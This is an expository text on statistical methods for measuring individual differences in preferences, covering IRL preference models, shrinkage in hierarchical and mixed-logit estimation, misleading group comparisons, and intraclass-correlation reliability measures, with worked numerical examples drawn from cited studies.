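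The model splits the problem into modules for the path, the targets and the obstacles, each with its own reward and discount factor. The value of walking towards an object is its reward multiplied by the discount factor raised to the power of its distance, and the values of all the objects add up. This formula avoids solving a full planning problem. The researchers estimated the rewards from three crossings and used them to predict the fourth, in which the path and objects were in new positions. When the students had to deal with the path, targets and obstacles together, the model's predicted directions were off by 28 degrees on average, compared with 51 degrees for a standard Bayesian IRL method.

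The estimates varied considerably from person to person. The reported standard errors imply that, when all three instructions applied, the reward for targets had a standard deviation of about 0.085 around a mean of 0.18. But Zhang and colleagues fitted each student separately, with no population level, so this standard deviation combines real differences with estimation error. They report that an analysis of variance showed individual differences.

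The meaning of that test depends on which estimates it used. The method produces four estimates per student and instruction, each leaving out one of the four crossings, so any two share two of their three crossings. The four estimates would therefore agree closely even if all the students were identical. If each crossing contributes independent error and each estimate is roughly an average over its crossings, treating the four as independent measurements would give an F statistic of about 9 for 25 identical students, well above the usual significance threshold of about 1.7.

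Zhang and colleagues also found that the rewards were stable across instructions. The average reward for targets was 0.177 when students followed the path and collected targets, and 0.180 when they also had to avoid obstacles. The averages could be this close because each student kept the same reward, or because individual estimates changed at random and the changes cancelled out. A better test is whether the *same* students had high estimates under both instructions. Each student's two estimates come from different crossings, so their covariance across students would estimate the between-person variance, as it does for repeated answers.

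*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) comes closer to a population model. A robot recommended actions to people trading off health against time, and Bayesian IRL updated its estimate of each person's weight on health after every decision. The weights on health and time had to sum to 1, which put everyone's weights on the same scale. For one experiment, the researchers ran the algorithm on earlier participants' data with a uniform prior, formed an "average" distribution to represent the general population, and used it as the starting distribution.

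Such an average can exaggerate how much people differ. If it is made by averaging the participants' individual distributions, it counts estimation error twice, because that error both shifts the centre of each distribution and widens it. If the between-person variance and the sampling variance are both 0.25, and the prior is flat enough to have little influence, the average distribution would have a variance of about 0.75. A hierarchical model is meant to estimate the between-person variance alone, which is 0.25. When the wider distribution is used as the prior for a new person, the robot relies too much on that person's first few decisions.

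Researchers have also used the mixture methods to sort people. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* describes a 2020 study that used expectation-maximisation and IRL to divide students into subtypes from records of their learning behaviour. The method could handle only discrete states, which the study built from 17 features. These subtypes should be interpreted as cautiously as any other latent classes.

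More recent work models differences between people while also describing the state in much more detail. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) in which readers of serialised fiction decide after each episode whether to continue. The study uses neural networks to estimate rewards from the chapter text, and its model allows for unobserved differences between readers. The results suggest that free access helps readers with a high willingness to pay get through weaker episodes and can increase their later purchases.

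Lee and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that a reader who quits gets a payoff of zero. This gives every reader's rewards the same reference point, but it also assumes that quitting is equally attractive to everyone. If a reader quits sooner because she has a better book waiting, the model will underestimate how much she likes the story.

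## Shrinkage: what happens to each person's estimate

Mixed logit and hierarchical IRL both shrink each person's estimated weights towards the population mean. This makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it also changes how much people appear to differ. Researchers who treat the shrunken estimates as ordinary data can therefore miss real differences or find false ones.

### The shrinkage formula

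Suppose a person's own choices give an estimate x with a sampling variance of σ², and the true weights in the population have a mean of μ and a variance of τ². If the errors and the true weights both follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule averages x and μ, weighting each by the reciprocal of its variance:

posterior mean = (x/σ² + μ/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by σ²τ² and rearranging gives

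posterior mean = μ + R × (x − μ), where R = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

R is the reliability, the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from true differences between people. If R is 0.5, half of that variance is noise, so the best guess is that half the distance between a person's estimate and the mean is also noise.

In the 20-choice example, the sampling variance is about 0.25. If the true weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, τ² is also 0.25 and R is about 0.50. An estimate of 2.0 then becomes 1 + 0.50 × (2.0 − 1), or 1.5. The same estimate would become 1.2 with five choices (R = 0.20) and 1.8 with 80 choices (R = 0.80).

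The mean squared error of the posterior means is (1 − R)τ², or 0.125 in this example. That is half the error from using either the raw estimates or the population mean for everyone. But shrinkage makes the estimates less accurate on average for people with unusual preferences. Someone with a true weight of 2 gets a posterior mean of about 1.5 on average. For people whose true weight is more than 0.87 from the mean, about 8% of this population, the raw estimate has the smaller expected squared error.

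With real choices the formula is only approximate, because the logit rule makes errors larger for people with strong preferences. An exact calculation for the same population gives these results:

| Times A chosen, out of 20 | Own estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| 18 | 2.20 | 1.47 |
| 20 | no finite estimate | 1.76 |

The estimate for someone who picks A 18 times therefore shrinks further than the formula predicts (to 1.47 instead of 1.60), and someone who picks A every time now gets a finite estimate.

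The model also estimates the mean it pulls people's estimates towards. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026), which pools results from groups or studies instead of people, shows that with a very wide prior this target becomes a weighted average of the separate estimates. More reliable estimates count more, so the target may differ from the true mean. Suppose half of a shop's customers buy often and have an average weight of 1.5, with a sampling variance of 0.06. The other half buy rarely and have an average weight of 0.5, with a sampling variance of 1. If the between-person variance is 0.5, the model will pull everyone's estimate towards about 1.2, although the true average is 1.0.

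### Three different spreads

The standard deviation of the raw estimates in the 20-choice example is √(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.71. Shrinkage multiplies every distance from the mean by R, so the posterior means have a standard deviation of 0.50 × 0.71, or 0.35. Neither figure matches the true 0.50, and the difference matters most for questions about the tails:

| | Standard deviation | Share below zero |
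|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates | 0.71 | 7.9% |
| True weights | 0.50 | 2.3% |
| Posterior means | 0.35 | 0.2% |

An analyst who counts the people who seem to dislike the feature will therefore get more than three times the true number with raw estimates and about a tenth of the true number with posterior means.

*Individual-specific posterior distributions from Mixed Logit models* (Sarrias, 2020) describes how shrinkage misleads applied researchers. They often report that implausible signs, such as a liking for higher prices, disappear when they look at individual estimates instead of the population distribution, and they conclude that the individual estimates are better. But posterior means always vary less than the population distribution, and the difference is larger when each person makes few choices, so the implausible signs may disappear only because of shrinkage. If the fitted distribution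 implies that 14% of people prefer a slower medical test, its shape may be wrong, and looking at posterior means hides the problem without fixing it.

The variance of the posterior means is Rτ², and the variance of the remaining uncertainty about each person is (1 − R)τ². The two add up to τ², the true between-person variance. Boehm, Marsman and colleagues (2018) warn in *On the importance of avoiding shortcuts in applying cognitive models* that raw estimates overstate between-person variance and posterior means understate it. Their argument about posterior means uses the variance of the remaining uncertainty about one person, which equals the variance of the posterior means only when R is 0.5. Their conclusion still holds, because Rτ² is smaller than τ² whenever there is noise.

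To describe how much people differ, researchers should report the model's estimate of τ² instead of the variance of either set of individual estimates. They can also draw a value for each person from her posterior distribution and calculate the spread of the draws, which includes both parts of the variance. Repeating this many times shows how uncertain the spread is. They can use the same draws to estimate the share of people below zero, although that estimate depends on the assumed shape of the population.

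### Individual estimates in mixed logit

*Individual-Level Parameters* (Train, 2009) introduces the mixed-logit version with a study of where people go fishing. Some anglers like sites with campgrounds, and others dislike the crowds. The estimated weights on campgrounds have a mean of 0.116 and a standard deviation of 1.655, which implies that 47% of anglers dislike campgrounds. Train then asks where in this distribution a particular angler lies.

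The answer comes from Bayes' rule. If f(β | μ, Σ) is the population density of the weights, the density for a person with a known record of choices is

h(β | choices) = P(choices | β) × f(β | μ, Σ) / P(choices)

This is the conditional distribution, and its mean is the person's posterior mean. Suppose an angler chooses a site with a campground over an otherwise identical site without one. That single choice raises the probability that she likes campgrounds from 53% to about 77%.

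The calculation reuses the draws from simulated maximum likelihood. In the lecture slides *Week 12*, Woerman explains that the analyst draws many sets of weights from the population distribution and averages them, counting each set in proportion to the probability it gives to the person's choices. In the earlier mixed-logit example, someone picked A 15 times out of 20, and draws of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 gave her choices probabilities of 6.3, 12.8 and 9.8 in a million. The weighted average is (0.5 × 6.3 + 1.0 × 12.8 + 1.5 × 9.8)/28.9 = 1.06, which happens to match the exact posterior mean.

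Whether the analyst estimates the population by maximum likelihood or with a Bayesian sampler matters little. Huber and Train (2000), in *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths*, find that the two approaches give similar individual estimates. The number of choices per person has a much larger effect on those estimates.

In Woerman's example, the data contain only one choice for each of 250 Californian households, the heating system it has, and some of the systems include air conditioning. The estimated weight on air conditioning has a mean of 10.9 and a standard deviation of 4.5 across households. Posterior means average about 11.9 for households with air conditioning and about 4.3 for those without. These averages give little information beyond which households have air conditioning. The standard deviation of 4.5 has a standard error of 3.6, so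 the data don't clearly show that households differ in this weight. For the two cost features, the estimated standard deviations are close to zero, so every household gets practically the same weight on each.

### How fast the estimates approach true tastes

Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, measured the effect of additional choices by simulation. They created 50 data sets of 300 customers choosing among three options. Two of the weights varied across customers, each with a mean and a standard deviation of 1. They used the true population distribution to calculate the posterior means, so the errors come only from having few choices per person:

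| Choices per person | Standard deviation of posterior means | Reliability (its square) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.24 |

The standard deviation of the estimates makes them look more informative than they are. After one choice, it is 41% of the standard deviation of true tastes, but the average error has fallen by only a tenth. Revelt and Train explain that posterior means can spread out by moving away from people's true weights as well as towards them. Reliability is a better guide because it is a share of the variance. Even after 50 choices, the average error is about a quarter of the standard deviation of true tastes.

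Adding more people makes the estimate of the population distribution more precise, but it doesn't solve this problem. Sarrias stresses that a person's estimate converges on her true weight only as the number of her own choices grows. Sarrias also notes that researchers have published individual estimates based on very few choices without checking whether the estimates were reliable.

Revelt and Train then applied the method to 361 households that each made 8 to 12 choices among four hypothetical electricity suppliers. In the model with normally distributed weights, the weight on contract length had an estimated standard deviation of 0.379 across the population. The households' posterior means had a standard deviation of 0.318, which is 84% as large and implies a reliability of about 0.70.

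Revelt and Train also describe individual customers. One had a posterior mean of +0.20 for the weight on an extra year of contract, compared with an average of −0.21. They conclude that this customer wants a long contract and suggest that the local utility offer one. The variances above imply a typical uncertainty of about 0.21 around each posterior mean. If that applies to this customer, there is roughly a one in six chance that the customer dislikes long contracts.

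The posterior distributions were still useful for prediction. Revelt and Train left out each household's last choice when fitting the model and then predicted it. The average probability the model gave to the option the household chose rose from 0.35 with the population distribution alone to 0.50 with the household's earlier choices included. This probability rose for 260 households, by 0.26 on average, and fell for 101, by 0.12 on average. Some of the last choices involved trade-offs that the earlier ones hadn't covered, which may explain some of the worse predictions.

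### Checking the population distribution

Shrinkage towards the wrong population distribution can distort every individual estimate. Revelt and Train propose checking the model by averaging everyone's conditional distributions, which should reproduce the population distribution if the model is right.

In their normal model, the weight on a tariff with higher daytime prices had an estimated population mean of −8.3. When they allowed for sampling error in the population parameters, the average across households was −9.2, which was close to the mean in a better-fitting model with a lognormal distribution for that weight. They took the gap between −8.3 and −9.2 as a sign that the normal distribution was wrong. The gap almost vanished when they used only the best-fitting population parameters, and they write that they don't understand why.

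Part of the explanation is that the agreement is automatic. With a normal population distribution, the likelihood reaches its maximum only where the average of the posterior means equals μ, since otherwise moving μ towards that average would increase the likelihood. The same is true of the variance. Comparing means and variances at the best-fitting parameters therefore can't show that the assumed shape is wrong. It is more useful to compare the whole averaged distribution, which may have two peaks or a long tail, with the assumed one, or to test predictions of choices left out of the fit. Both checks work better when each person has made many choices, because with few choices the conditional distributions mostly repeat the assumed shape.

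### How shrinkage hides differences

Shrinkage can hide a small group with unusual preferences. Suppose 95% of people have a weight of 1 on a feature and 5% have a weight of −1. The population mean is 0.9 and the between-person variance is 0.19. With 20 choices per person, the reliability is about 0.43, so a normal model shrinks an estimate of −1 to 0.9 − 0.43 × 1.9, or about 0.1, which makes people who clearly dislike the feature appear to like it slightly.

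The choices contain enough information to avoid this mistake. A latent-class model with the correct two types would give someone who picks A only 5 times out of 20 a probability above 99.9% of belonging to the minority, and a posterior mean of −1. The normal model pulls her estimate toward the mean because a weight so far from it is unlikely under a normal distribution. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulations that compared ways of estimating treatment effects in subgroups of clinical trial patients. Models that shrank all the subgroup effects with a normal prior tended to do less well, particularly when a single patient characteristic drove most of the differences.

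Shrinkage can also hide differences when two parameters trade off against each other. Suppose each has a population mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25. The choices determine their sum precisely, with a sampling variance of 0.02, but their difference poorly, with a sampling variance of 2. A person whose own estimates are 0.5 and 0.5 gets posterior means of 0.48 and 0.48. A person whose own estimates are 0.5 and −0.5 gets 0.1 and −0.1, because the difference shrinks by 80%.

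*Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models* (Scheibehenne and Pachur, 2014) reports this pattern in real data. In two sessions a week apart, 64 people each made 138 choices between lotteries. The researchers fitted two models of risky choice, each with one parameter for how strongly a larger payoff raises a lottery's value and another for how consistently people choose the lottery they value more. Raising one parameter has much the same effect as raising the other, and the estimates of their group means were correlated at −0.92 in one model and −0.82 in the other.

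In one of the models, estimates of people's choice consistency ranged from near 0 to about 4 when each person was fitted separately, but only from roughly 0.1 to 0.3 in the hierarchical model. Some of the lost variation was real, because people with extreme values in one session tended to have them in the other. Shrinkage can therefore lower the correlation between sessions. When Scheibehenne and Pachur fixed choice consistency at its earlier estimates, estimates of the payoff parameter shrank far less. They conclude that the strong shrinkage came from difficulty identifying the parameters, not from a flaw in hierarchical estimation.

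The hierarchical model still had an advantage when data were scarce. With all 138 choices from the first session, it predicted people's second-session choices about as accurately as separate fits, measured by the average probability each method gave to the options people chose. With only 14 choices per person, it did about 4% better.

### How shrinkage creates group differences

Researchers often compare two groups, such as patients and healthy volunteers, by fitting a hierarchical model with a separate population distribution for each group and then running a t test on everyone's posterior means. The model pulls each person's estimate towards the mean of their own group. This reduces the variation within each group, so the t test overstates the evidence that the groups differ.

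Suppose two groups of 50 people have the same true distribution of weights, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and everyone makes 20 choices. By chance, the raw estimates average 0.9 in one group and 1.1 in the other. The result of the comparison depends on how the researcher analyses the data:

| Analysis | Difference | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
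| Posterior means, one prior for everyone | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Posterior means, separate prior for each group | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

Separate priors leave the group averages unchanged but halve the spread of estimates within each group, so the standard error is half what it should be. A test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would report a difference between identical groups about 33% of the time. The rate would be about 70% with five choices per person and about 12% with 80. Recruiting more people wouldn't reduce these rates, because the standard error would still be too small by the same factor.

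Boehm and colleagues confirmed the problem in simulations. They generated response times for two groups of up to 30 people, with between 2 and 30 measurements per person. When they ran t tests on individual estimates from a hierarchical model, the false-positive rate reached six times the nominal 5%. The rate was highest with many people and few measurements each.

A single prior for everyone avoids the false positives here, because it shrinks the difference and the spread by the same proportion. But it also halves real differences, so if the groups' true means were 0.4 apart, their posterior means would be only about 0.2 apart. Raw estimates preserve the size of the difference on average, but their extra noise makes it harder to detect and makes it look smaller relative to the variation between people. For example, a true difference of 0.25 is half a standard deviation of the true values,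 but only 0.35 standard deviations of the raw estimates. With separate priors, it is 0.71 standard deviations of the posterior means.

### Putting groups inside the model

The remedy is to make the group difference a parameter of the hierarchical model:

weight of person i = μ + δ × group_i + u_i

Here group_i is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, δ is the difference between the group means, and u_i is the person's deviation from their group's mean, with variance τ². The model estimates δ from everyone's choices, and its standard error includes both the real variation between people and the noise in their choices. In the example above, the estimate of δ is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.14, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.48. The researcher uses this interval to judge the group difference and doesn't test the posterior means.

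This model also avoids the choice between one prior for everyone, which assumes that δ is zero, and separate priors, which let δ take any value. A prior for δ with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 would reduce the estimated difference from 0.20 to 0.13. Estimates for members of the two groups would then shrink towards 0.93 and 1.07.

The same approach works for characteristics such as age or income. Revelt and Train recommend including demographics in the mixed logit instead of relating them to individual estimates afterwards. Suppose weights rise by 0.2 with each decade of age. A researcher who leaves age out of the model and then regresses the posterior means on it will find a slope of only about 0.1, because the model has pulled the estimates for old and young people towards the same mean.

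Putting age in the model also improves the individual estimates. If age accounts for 0.09 of the between-person variance of 0.25, the remaining variance is 0.16 and its reliability is 0.39. A person with a raw estimate of 2.0, from an age group with an average of 1.3, gets a posterior mean of 1.3 + 0.39 × 0.7, or 1.57, instead of 1.5. But these posterior means reflect the fitted effect of age, so regressing them on age would repeat the mistake of testing posterior means that use separate group priors. The evidence about age is the model's estimated slope and its uncertainty.

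Some software can't include such characteristics. Boehm and colleagues ran t tests on the estimated group means and variances instead of the individual estimates, but false positives still reached four times the nominal rate. They suggest drawing several complete sets of individual values from the posterior distribution, analysing each set, and combining the results while accounting for the variation between sets. This restores the uncertainty that posterior means leave out, but it can't restore an effect that the model has shrunk, so draws from a model without age would still give a slope of about 0.1.

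## Intraclass correlation and other reliability statistics

The reliability R, which determines how far a person's estimate shrinks, is an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the variance between people divided by the total variance. If each person is measured twice, with independent errors of the same size, the ICC also equals the correlation between the two measurements across people. Researchers use ICCs to judge whether a task can tell people apart. A common guideline rates an ICC below 0.40 as poor and one of 0.75 or more as excellent. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* (Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno, 2022) applies this guideline to a learning task. But data from the same people doing the same task can give very different ICCs, depending on what counts as one measurement.

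### Choices, estimates and sessions

In the 20-choice example, with true weights that have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the ICC can take any of these values:

| Measurement | ICC |
|---|---|
| A single choice between A and B | 0.05 |
| A weight estimated from 20 choices | 0.50 |
| A weight estimated from 80 choices | 0.80 |
| A weight estimated from 20 choices, compared between two sessions | 0.40 |

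The ICC of a single choice is the correlation between two answers the same person gives to the same question. People's probabilities of choosing A have a variance of 0.0094, and a single choice has a variance of 0.20, so the ICC is 0.0094/0.20, or about 0.05. Software for logit models may report 0.07 instead, because it divides the variance of the weights by the sum of that variance and the variance of the hidden terms in the utilities (0.25/(0.25 + 3.29)).

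The Spearman-Brown formula converts the ICC of one choice into the ICC of a score based on k choices:

ICC of k choices = k × ICC of one choice / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC of one choice)

This gives a reliability of 0.50 with 20 choices and 0.80 with 80, so a task can produce reliable estimates even if each choice carries almost no information about a person.

The value for two sessions is lower because preferences can change between sessions. The table assumes that 0.20 of the true variance of 0.25 is stable and that the other 0.05 comes from passing influences such as mood. With a sampling variance of 0.25, the estimates in each session have a total variance of 0.50, of which 0.20 is common to both sessions.

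For repeated sessions, researchers also choose between a consistency ICC, which ignores a change that affects everyone equally, and an agreement ICC, which counts that change as error. If everyone's weight rose by 0.3 between sessions, perhaps through practice, the consistency ICC would stay at 0.40 and the agreement ICC would fall to 0.37.

### The same ICC from different populations

A low ICC can mean that people are similar or that the test is short. A high one can come from large differences or from a very long test:

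| Standard deviation of true weights | Choices per person | ICC of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 0.80 |

In the last row, people hardly differ, but 2,000 choices per person would be enough to measure those small differences well. An ICC therefore can't replace an estimate of the between-person variance τ², and researchers comparing two tasks need to account for the number of choices in each.

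The ICC also depends on who takes part. Waltmann and colleagues excluded two of their 40 participants, both of whom had performed at chance level and were more than three standard deviations from everyone else in accuracy. Including them would have increased the variance between people, which could have made the task look more reliable without measuring the other 38 any better.

A strong average effect is not evidence of reliability. If a feature matters a lot to everyone, and by about the same amount, its average weight will be large but its ICC will be close to zero. Waltmann and colleagues point out that experimental psychologists designed many standard tasks to keep differences between people small, which makes an average effect easier to detect but individual differences harder to measure.

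### Removing trial-level noise

In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word is printed, and they are slower when the word spells a different colour. A person's score is the difference in average reaction time between conflicting and matching words. Researchers usually calculate this score for each of two sessions and then find the ICC of the scores. But averaging doesn't remove all the noise from individual trials. *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models for identifying individual differences* explains that the remaining noise is hidden in the total variance and lowers the ICC.

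Chen, Pine and colleagues (2021), in *Trial and error*, fit a hierarchical model to the individual trials instead. For a single condition, such as matching words, the model is

reaction time = session average + person's deviation in that session + trial noise

Each person's deviations in the two sessions come from a joint normal distribution with a correlation of ρ. The model estimates ρ together with the size of the trial noise, so the noise doesn't lower ρ. If people differ by the same amount in both sessions, the conventional ICC is

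single condition: ICC = ρ / (1 + ratio²/m)

difference between conditions: ICC = ρ / (1 + 2 × ratio²/m)

Here m is the number of trials per condition, and the ratio is the standard deviation of the trial noise divided by the standard deviation between people. The formula doesn't include the number of people, so recruiting more of them won't close the gap.

Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on Stroop data from 47 people, with 240 trials per condition in each session. They also used a flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow surrounded by other arrows:

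| Score | Conventional ICC | Hierarchical estimate of ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop, matching words | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Stroop, conflicting words | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Stroop, difference | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Flanker, conflicting minus matching arrows | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Flanker, errors minus correct answers | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The gap is largest for differences between similar conditions. Subtracting one average from another adds their noise together and removes much of what distinguishes people, such as being generally fast or slow. In the Stroop data, trial noise is three to four times the spread between people in each condition, but 12.6 times the spread between people in the difference.

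The size of the gap for the Stroop difference is uncertain. According to the formula, the conventional ICC should be 43% of ρ, but dividing 0.49 by 0.43 gives 1.14, which is impossible for a correlation. A standard mixed model returned exactly 1.0 because its numerical search got stuck at the upper limit. The estimate of 0.71 comes from a Bayesian model that allows for the long tail of slow reaction times, while a version with normally distributed noise gave 0.96 and fitted the data worst. The 95% interval around 0.71 runs from 0.32 to 0.99, so it includes the ICC of 0.49, which Chen and colleagues describe as clearly too low.

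This uncertainty is one reason Chen and colleagues say tasks may need more than 100 trials. They report ratios of up to 10 for single conditions and above 20 for differences. With 100 trials, the conventional ICC is half of ρ for a single condition with a ratio of 10, and a ninth of ρ for a difference with a ratio of 20. The hierarchical model corrects this underestimate on average, but its estimate of ρ becomes very imprecise. In their simulations with a ratio of 10, a reasonably precise estimate could require at least 100 trials and 100 people, and adding trials helped slightly more than adding people.

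Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Han and colleagues in which the conventional ICC was 0.46 with 5 trials, 0.74 with 30 and 0.84 with 70. Fitting the formula for a single condition to the first and last figures suggests the ICC would level off at about 0.90. Two laboratories could therefore report very different reliabilities for the same task only because one used more trials.

### Reliable weights and reliable estimates

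The correlation ρ describes people's unobserved true scores. A researcher can use it to judge whether a preference is stable enough to be worth measuring, but not how accurate her estimates are. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* suggests that conventional ICCs may be inappropriate for cognitive control tasks because they ignore variation between trials. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure how stable people are. But average scores contain trial noise, so if the researcher is going to use them, her measure of reliability should reflect that noise, as the conventional ICC does.

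In the two-session example, the true weights have a correlation of 0.20/0.25 = 0.80 between sessions. Each session's estimates have a reliability of 0.50 as measures of the weights in that session. Multiplying the two gives the correlation between the estimates:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

Suppose the true weights in one session correlate at 0.30 with age. The raw estimates will correlate at 0.30 × √0.50 = 0.21, because estimation error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability. A researcher who used 0.80 as the reliability would expect 0.27 and plan too small a study.

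Separating the two factors also shows how to improve the measurement. Doubling the choices per session to 40 would raise the reliability of each session's estimates to 0.67 and the correlation between sessions to 0.53. Eliminating all real change between sessions would raise that correlation only to 0.50. If the true weights instead had a correlation of 0.50 between sessions and each session's reliability were already 0.80, averaging over several sessions would help more than adding choices to each session.

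### Reliability from a single session

A hierarchical model can estimate reliability without a second session. The variance of the posterior means and the average posterior variance add up to the between-person variance, and the first one's share of that total is the reliability:

reliability = variance of posterior means / (variance of posterior means + average posterior variance)

In the 20-choice example, both variances are 0.125, so the reliability is 0.50. Arslan (2024) worked out this approach for multilevel regressions in *The reliability of multilevel parameters in Bayesian regressions* and later learned that Du Toit had described it in 2003 under the name empirical reliability.

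Bignardi, Kievit and Bürkner (2025), in *A general method for estimating reliability using Bayesian Measurement Uncertainty*, propose a related statistic called relative measurement uncertainty (RMU). It needs only the draws that a Bayesian sampler already produces:

1. Fit the model and keep many posterior draws of each person's weight.
2. Take two of these draws for each person.
3. Calculate the correlation between the first and second draws across people.
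4. Repeat with new pairs until the draws run out.
5. Use the average correlation as the estimate of reliability, and the spread of the correlations to form an interval.

If the data determine each person's weight precisely, her two draws will be close together and the correlation will be near 1. The correlation falls toward zero as the data become less informative about individuals, because the two draws become less closely related. In the 20-choice example, two draws for the same person share only her posterior mean, so their covariance across people is 0.125. Each set of draws has a variance of 0.25, so the correlation is again 0.50.

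Bignardi and colleagues report that the method gave accurate estimates and well-calibrated intervals in simulations with linear factor models, signal detection models and reinforcement learning models. Its errors were smaller than those of three established measures, including split-half reliability, which compares estimates from two halves of the same test. The method suits choice models in which people face different options because, unlike many older methods, it doesn't require a questionnaire with a fixed set of items.

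Both statistics count a passing mood as stable preference, so they would give a reliability of 0.50 instead of 0.40 in the two-session example. They also depend on the fitted model. In the earlier example with an inverse Wishart prior and 200 identical people, the model estimated a between-person variance of 0.22. With a sampling variance of 0.25, a single-session statistic would be about 0.22/(0.22 + 0.25) = 0.47, even though the people don't differ. The correlation between separate estimates from two sessions would be close to zero, which would show that the 0.47 is wrong.

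### When hierarchical estimation improves reliability

Several studies have reported higher reliability for hierarchical estimates than for separate fits. Shrinkage alone can't explain this. If everyone's estimate shrinks towards the mean by the same proportion, the relative distances between people stay the same, so the correlation between sessions doesn't change. In the 20-choice example with stable preferences, the correlation is 0.50 for both raw estimates and posterior means.

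The correlation can rise when some people provide more data than others. Suppose half of the people in the example make 80 choices per session and the other half make 5, and their preferences don't change between sessions. Treating the errors as normal gives these results:

| | Raw estimates | Posterior means |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between sessions, people with 80 choices | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between sessions, people with 5 choices | 0.20 | 0.20 |
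| Correlation between sessions, everyone | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Squared correlation with true weights, everyone | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Shrinkage raises the overall correlation but leaves the correlation within each half unchanged. It pulls the estimates for people with 5 choices close to the mean, where they have little effect on the overall correlation, but it doesn't make those estimates more reliable relative to one another.

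Part of the improvement is real, since the squared correlation with the true weights rises from 0.32 to 0.50. But the correlation of 0.68 between sessions exaggerates it. With equal precision, the squared correlation with the true weights and the correlation between sessions would be the same, and researchers often assume they are. Someone who took 0.68 as the reliability would expect a true correlation of 0.30 with age to appear as 0.25, but it would appear as 0.21. RMU would give the correct reliability of 0.50 here.

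Estimating several parameters together can have a similar effect. In the earlier example of two parameters whose sum is much easier to estimate than their difference, the correlation between sessions for one parameter would rise from 0.33 with raw estimates to 0.83 with posterior means. The squared correlation with the true parameter would rise less, from 0.33 to 0.58, because the posterior means consistently reproduce the sum but reflect little of the difference.

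Real learning tasks have both problems. Waltmann and colleagues asked people to choose repeatedly between two cards, one of which won more often, and switched the better card five times. They fitted models that describe how quickly a person learns from wins and losses and how strongly rewards affect their choices. Reliability was very poor when they fitted each person separately by maximum likelihood. In the best-fitting model, reliability was fair to excellent when they also estimated a population distribution. Some of this gain probably comes from better estimates, but correlations between sessions can't show how much.

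### Sharing information between sessions

The correlation can rise further when one model covers both sessions. The model uses the choices from each session to help estimate the weights in the other, so an error in one session affects both estimates.

In the two-session example, the true weights have a correlation of 0.80. Suppose someone has raw estimates of 2.0 in the first session and 1.0 in the second. Modelling the sessions separately gives posterior means of 1.50 and 1.00. A joint model that knows the correlation gives 1.40 and 1.24, which are much closer together. Across the whole population, the different calculations give:

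| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Correlation of posterior means, sessions modelled separately | 0.40 |
| Correlation of true weights, as estimated within the joint model | 0.80 |
| Correlation of posterior means from the joint model | 0.94 |

The last figure is higher than the correlation of the true weights, so it can't measure reliability. The joint model makes each session's estimates more accurate, but their squared correlation with the true weights rises only from 0.50 to 0.60.

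Waltmann and colleagues found the same pattern in 38 people who did the card task twice, a week apart, with 160 choices each time:

| Measure | Separate models | Joint model, individual estimates | Joint model, estimated variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better card | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Repeating a wrong choice after two losses | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Staying with or leaving a card after a loss | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
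| Difference in reaction time after wins and losses | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The final column takes the ICC directly from the variances in the joint model instead of calculating it from individual estimates. To check which method was accurate, Waltmann and colleagues simulated 500 data sets with known correlations between sessions. For yes-or-no data, ICCs were much too low when calculated from separate models and moderately too high when calculated from the joint model's individual estimates. ICCs taken directly from the joint model's variances showed no obvious bias.

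These simulations compared each ICC with the correlation between people's true scores. The separate models' ICCs were too low because their estimates contain noise, which matters to a researcher who plans to use those estimates. The simulations therefore support using the joint model's variances to measure how stable people are. They don't show that individual estimates are that reliable, and none of the ICCs in the middle column should be used to measure the reliability of those estimates.

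### When one ICC does not fit everyone

A single ICC assumes that everyone's measurements are equally noisy. If they aren't, each person has her own reliability:

ICC for person i = τ² / (τ² + noise variance of person i)

Trial-to-trial noise, and therefore reliability, can differ greatly between people. In a counting version of the Stroop task, 121 people each completed about 90 trials. The standard deviation of a person's reaction times ranged from 94 to 321 milliseconds, so the noisiest person had nearly 12 times the variance of the steadiest. The usual ICC for a single trial was 0.21, but individual ICCs ranged from 0.08 to 0.51. For about half of the people, the 90% interval excluded the average. In a flanker task with 47 people and 240 trials per condition, the largest noise variance was more than 20 times the smallest, and individual ICCs ranged from 0.05 to 0.55.

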